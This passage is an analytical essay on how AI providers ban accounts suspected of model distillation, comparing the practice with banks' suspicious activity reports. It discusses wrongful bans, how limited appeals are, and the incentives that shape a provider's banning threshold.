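Identity checks also exclude the hundreds of millions of people worldwide who have no official proof of identity, and others who have only a document that the provider doesn't accept. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This might be a useful limit on sybils, but if a freelance programmer looks after the accounts of four small businesses, somebody at each of the other three has to go through the check.

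### What appeals leave out

Nobody seems to have published a count of customers wrongly banned for distillation in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI let banned users appeal, but neither appears to have disclosed how many distillation bans it has reversed. Unlike a bank that has filed a SAR, a provider is free to explain its suspicions, but a detailed explanation would help real copiers avoid the next ban.

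Even if providers published the number of successful appeals, it would probably understate their mistakes. In the example at the start of the section, the provider bans about 14,500 accounts, of which 10,000 are honest. Suppose 30 percent of the honest customers appeal and the provider believes half of them. It restores 1,500 accounts, about 10 percent of those it banned. Treating every other ban as correct would put the detector's precision at 90 percent, when it is 31 percent. The other honest customers may have moved to a competitor or given up.

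A provider could better measure mistaken bans by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not the customers complained. It would also have to check some accounts it hadn't flagged to estimate how many copiers it was missing. The number of bans doesn't measure either kind of error, just as the number of SARs doesn't measure how much crime a bank has prevented.

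### Who pays for a mistake?

Regulators fine banks for missing suspicious activity but rarely for reporting too much. If 21 hours of work on a SAR cost a bank about $1,000, and failing to report a launderer cost it $1 million in fines on average, the bank would save money by reporting anyone with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a launderer. Most of those reports would be useless to investigators. Jensen and colleagues describe an economic model by Takáts in which large fines lead banks to "cry wolf" and bury valuable reports among worthless ones. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* says that many SARs described unusual but lawful activity and left out information that investigators needed.

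Banks also earn money from launderers, so they have a reason not to look too closely at lucrative customers. Filing a SAR and keeping the account protects the bank from one kind of penalty and preserves its income, which may help explain why Commonwealth Bank did so little about customers it already suspected. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that almost every large American and western European bank has paid fines for laundering violations, and that the fines seem not to have hurt banks' share prices.

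No regulator fines a model provider for failing to report a copier, so it has little reason to flood anyone with reports. Its mistakes are more likely to come from bans. Suppose stopping a copier's account is worth *B* to the provider and banning an honest customer costs it *H*. Banning an account makes sense for the provider if the probability that the account belongs to a copier is greater than

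$$\frac{H}{B+H}$$

If *B* is $200 and *H* is $100 in lost revenue, the provider should ban any account that is more than 33 percent likely to be a copier's. But if the ban also costs an honest customer $5,000 in lost business, a provider that counts this loss should be more than 96 percent sure before banning. Providers' terms usually limit what a customer can claim, so a provider that considers only its own revenue will ban too readily. Losing a large business customer would cost the provider far more than $100, so it will probably treat such customers more carefully than individuals.

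A provider may also benefit from banning an honest customer who competes with it. Many companies that buy access to a model sell coding assistants or other products that compete with the provider's own, and the provider decides whether they have broken its rules. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had violated its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A small startup might find it harder to get such an exception.
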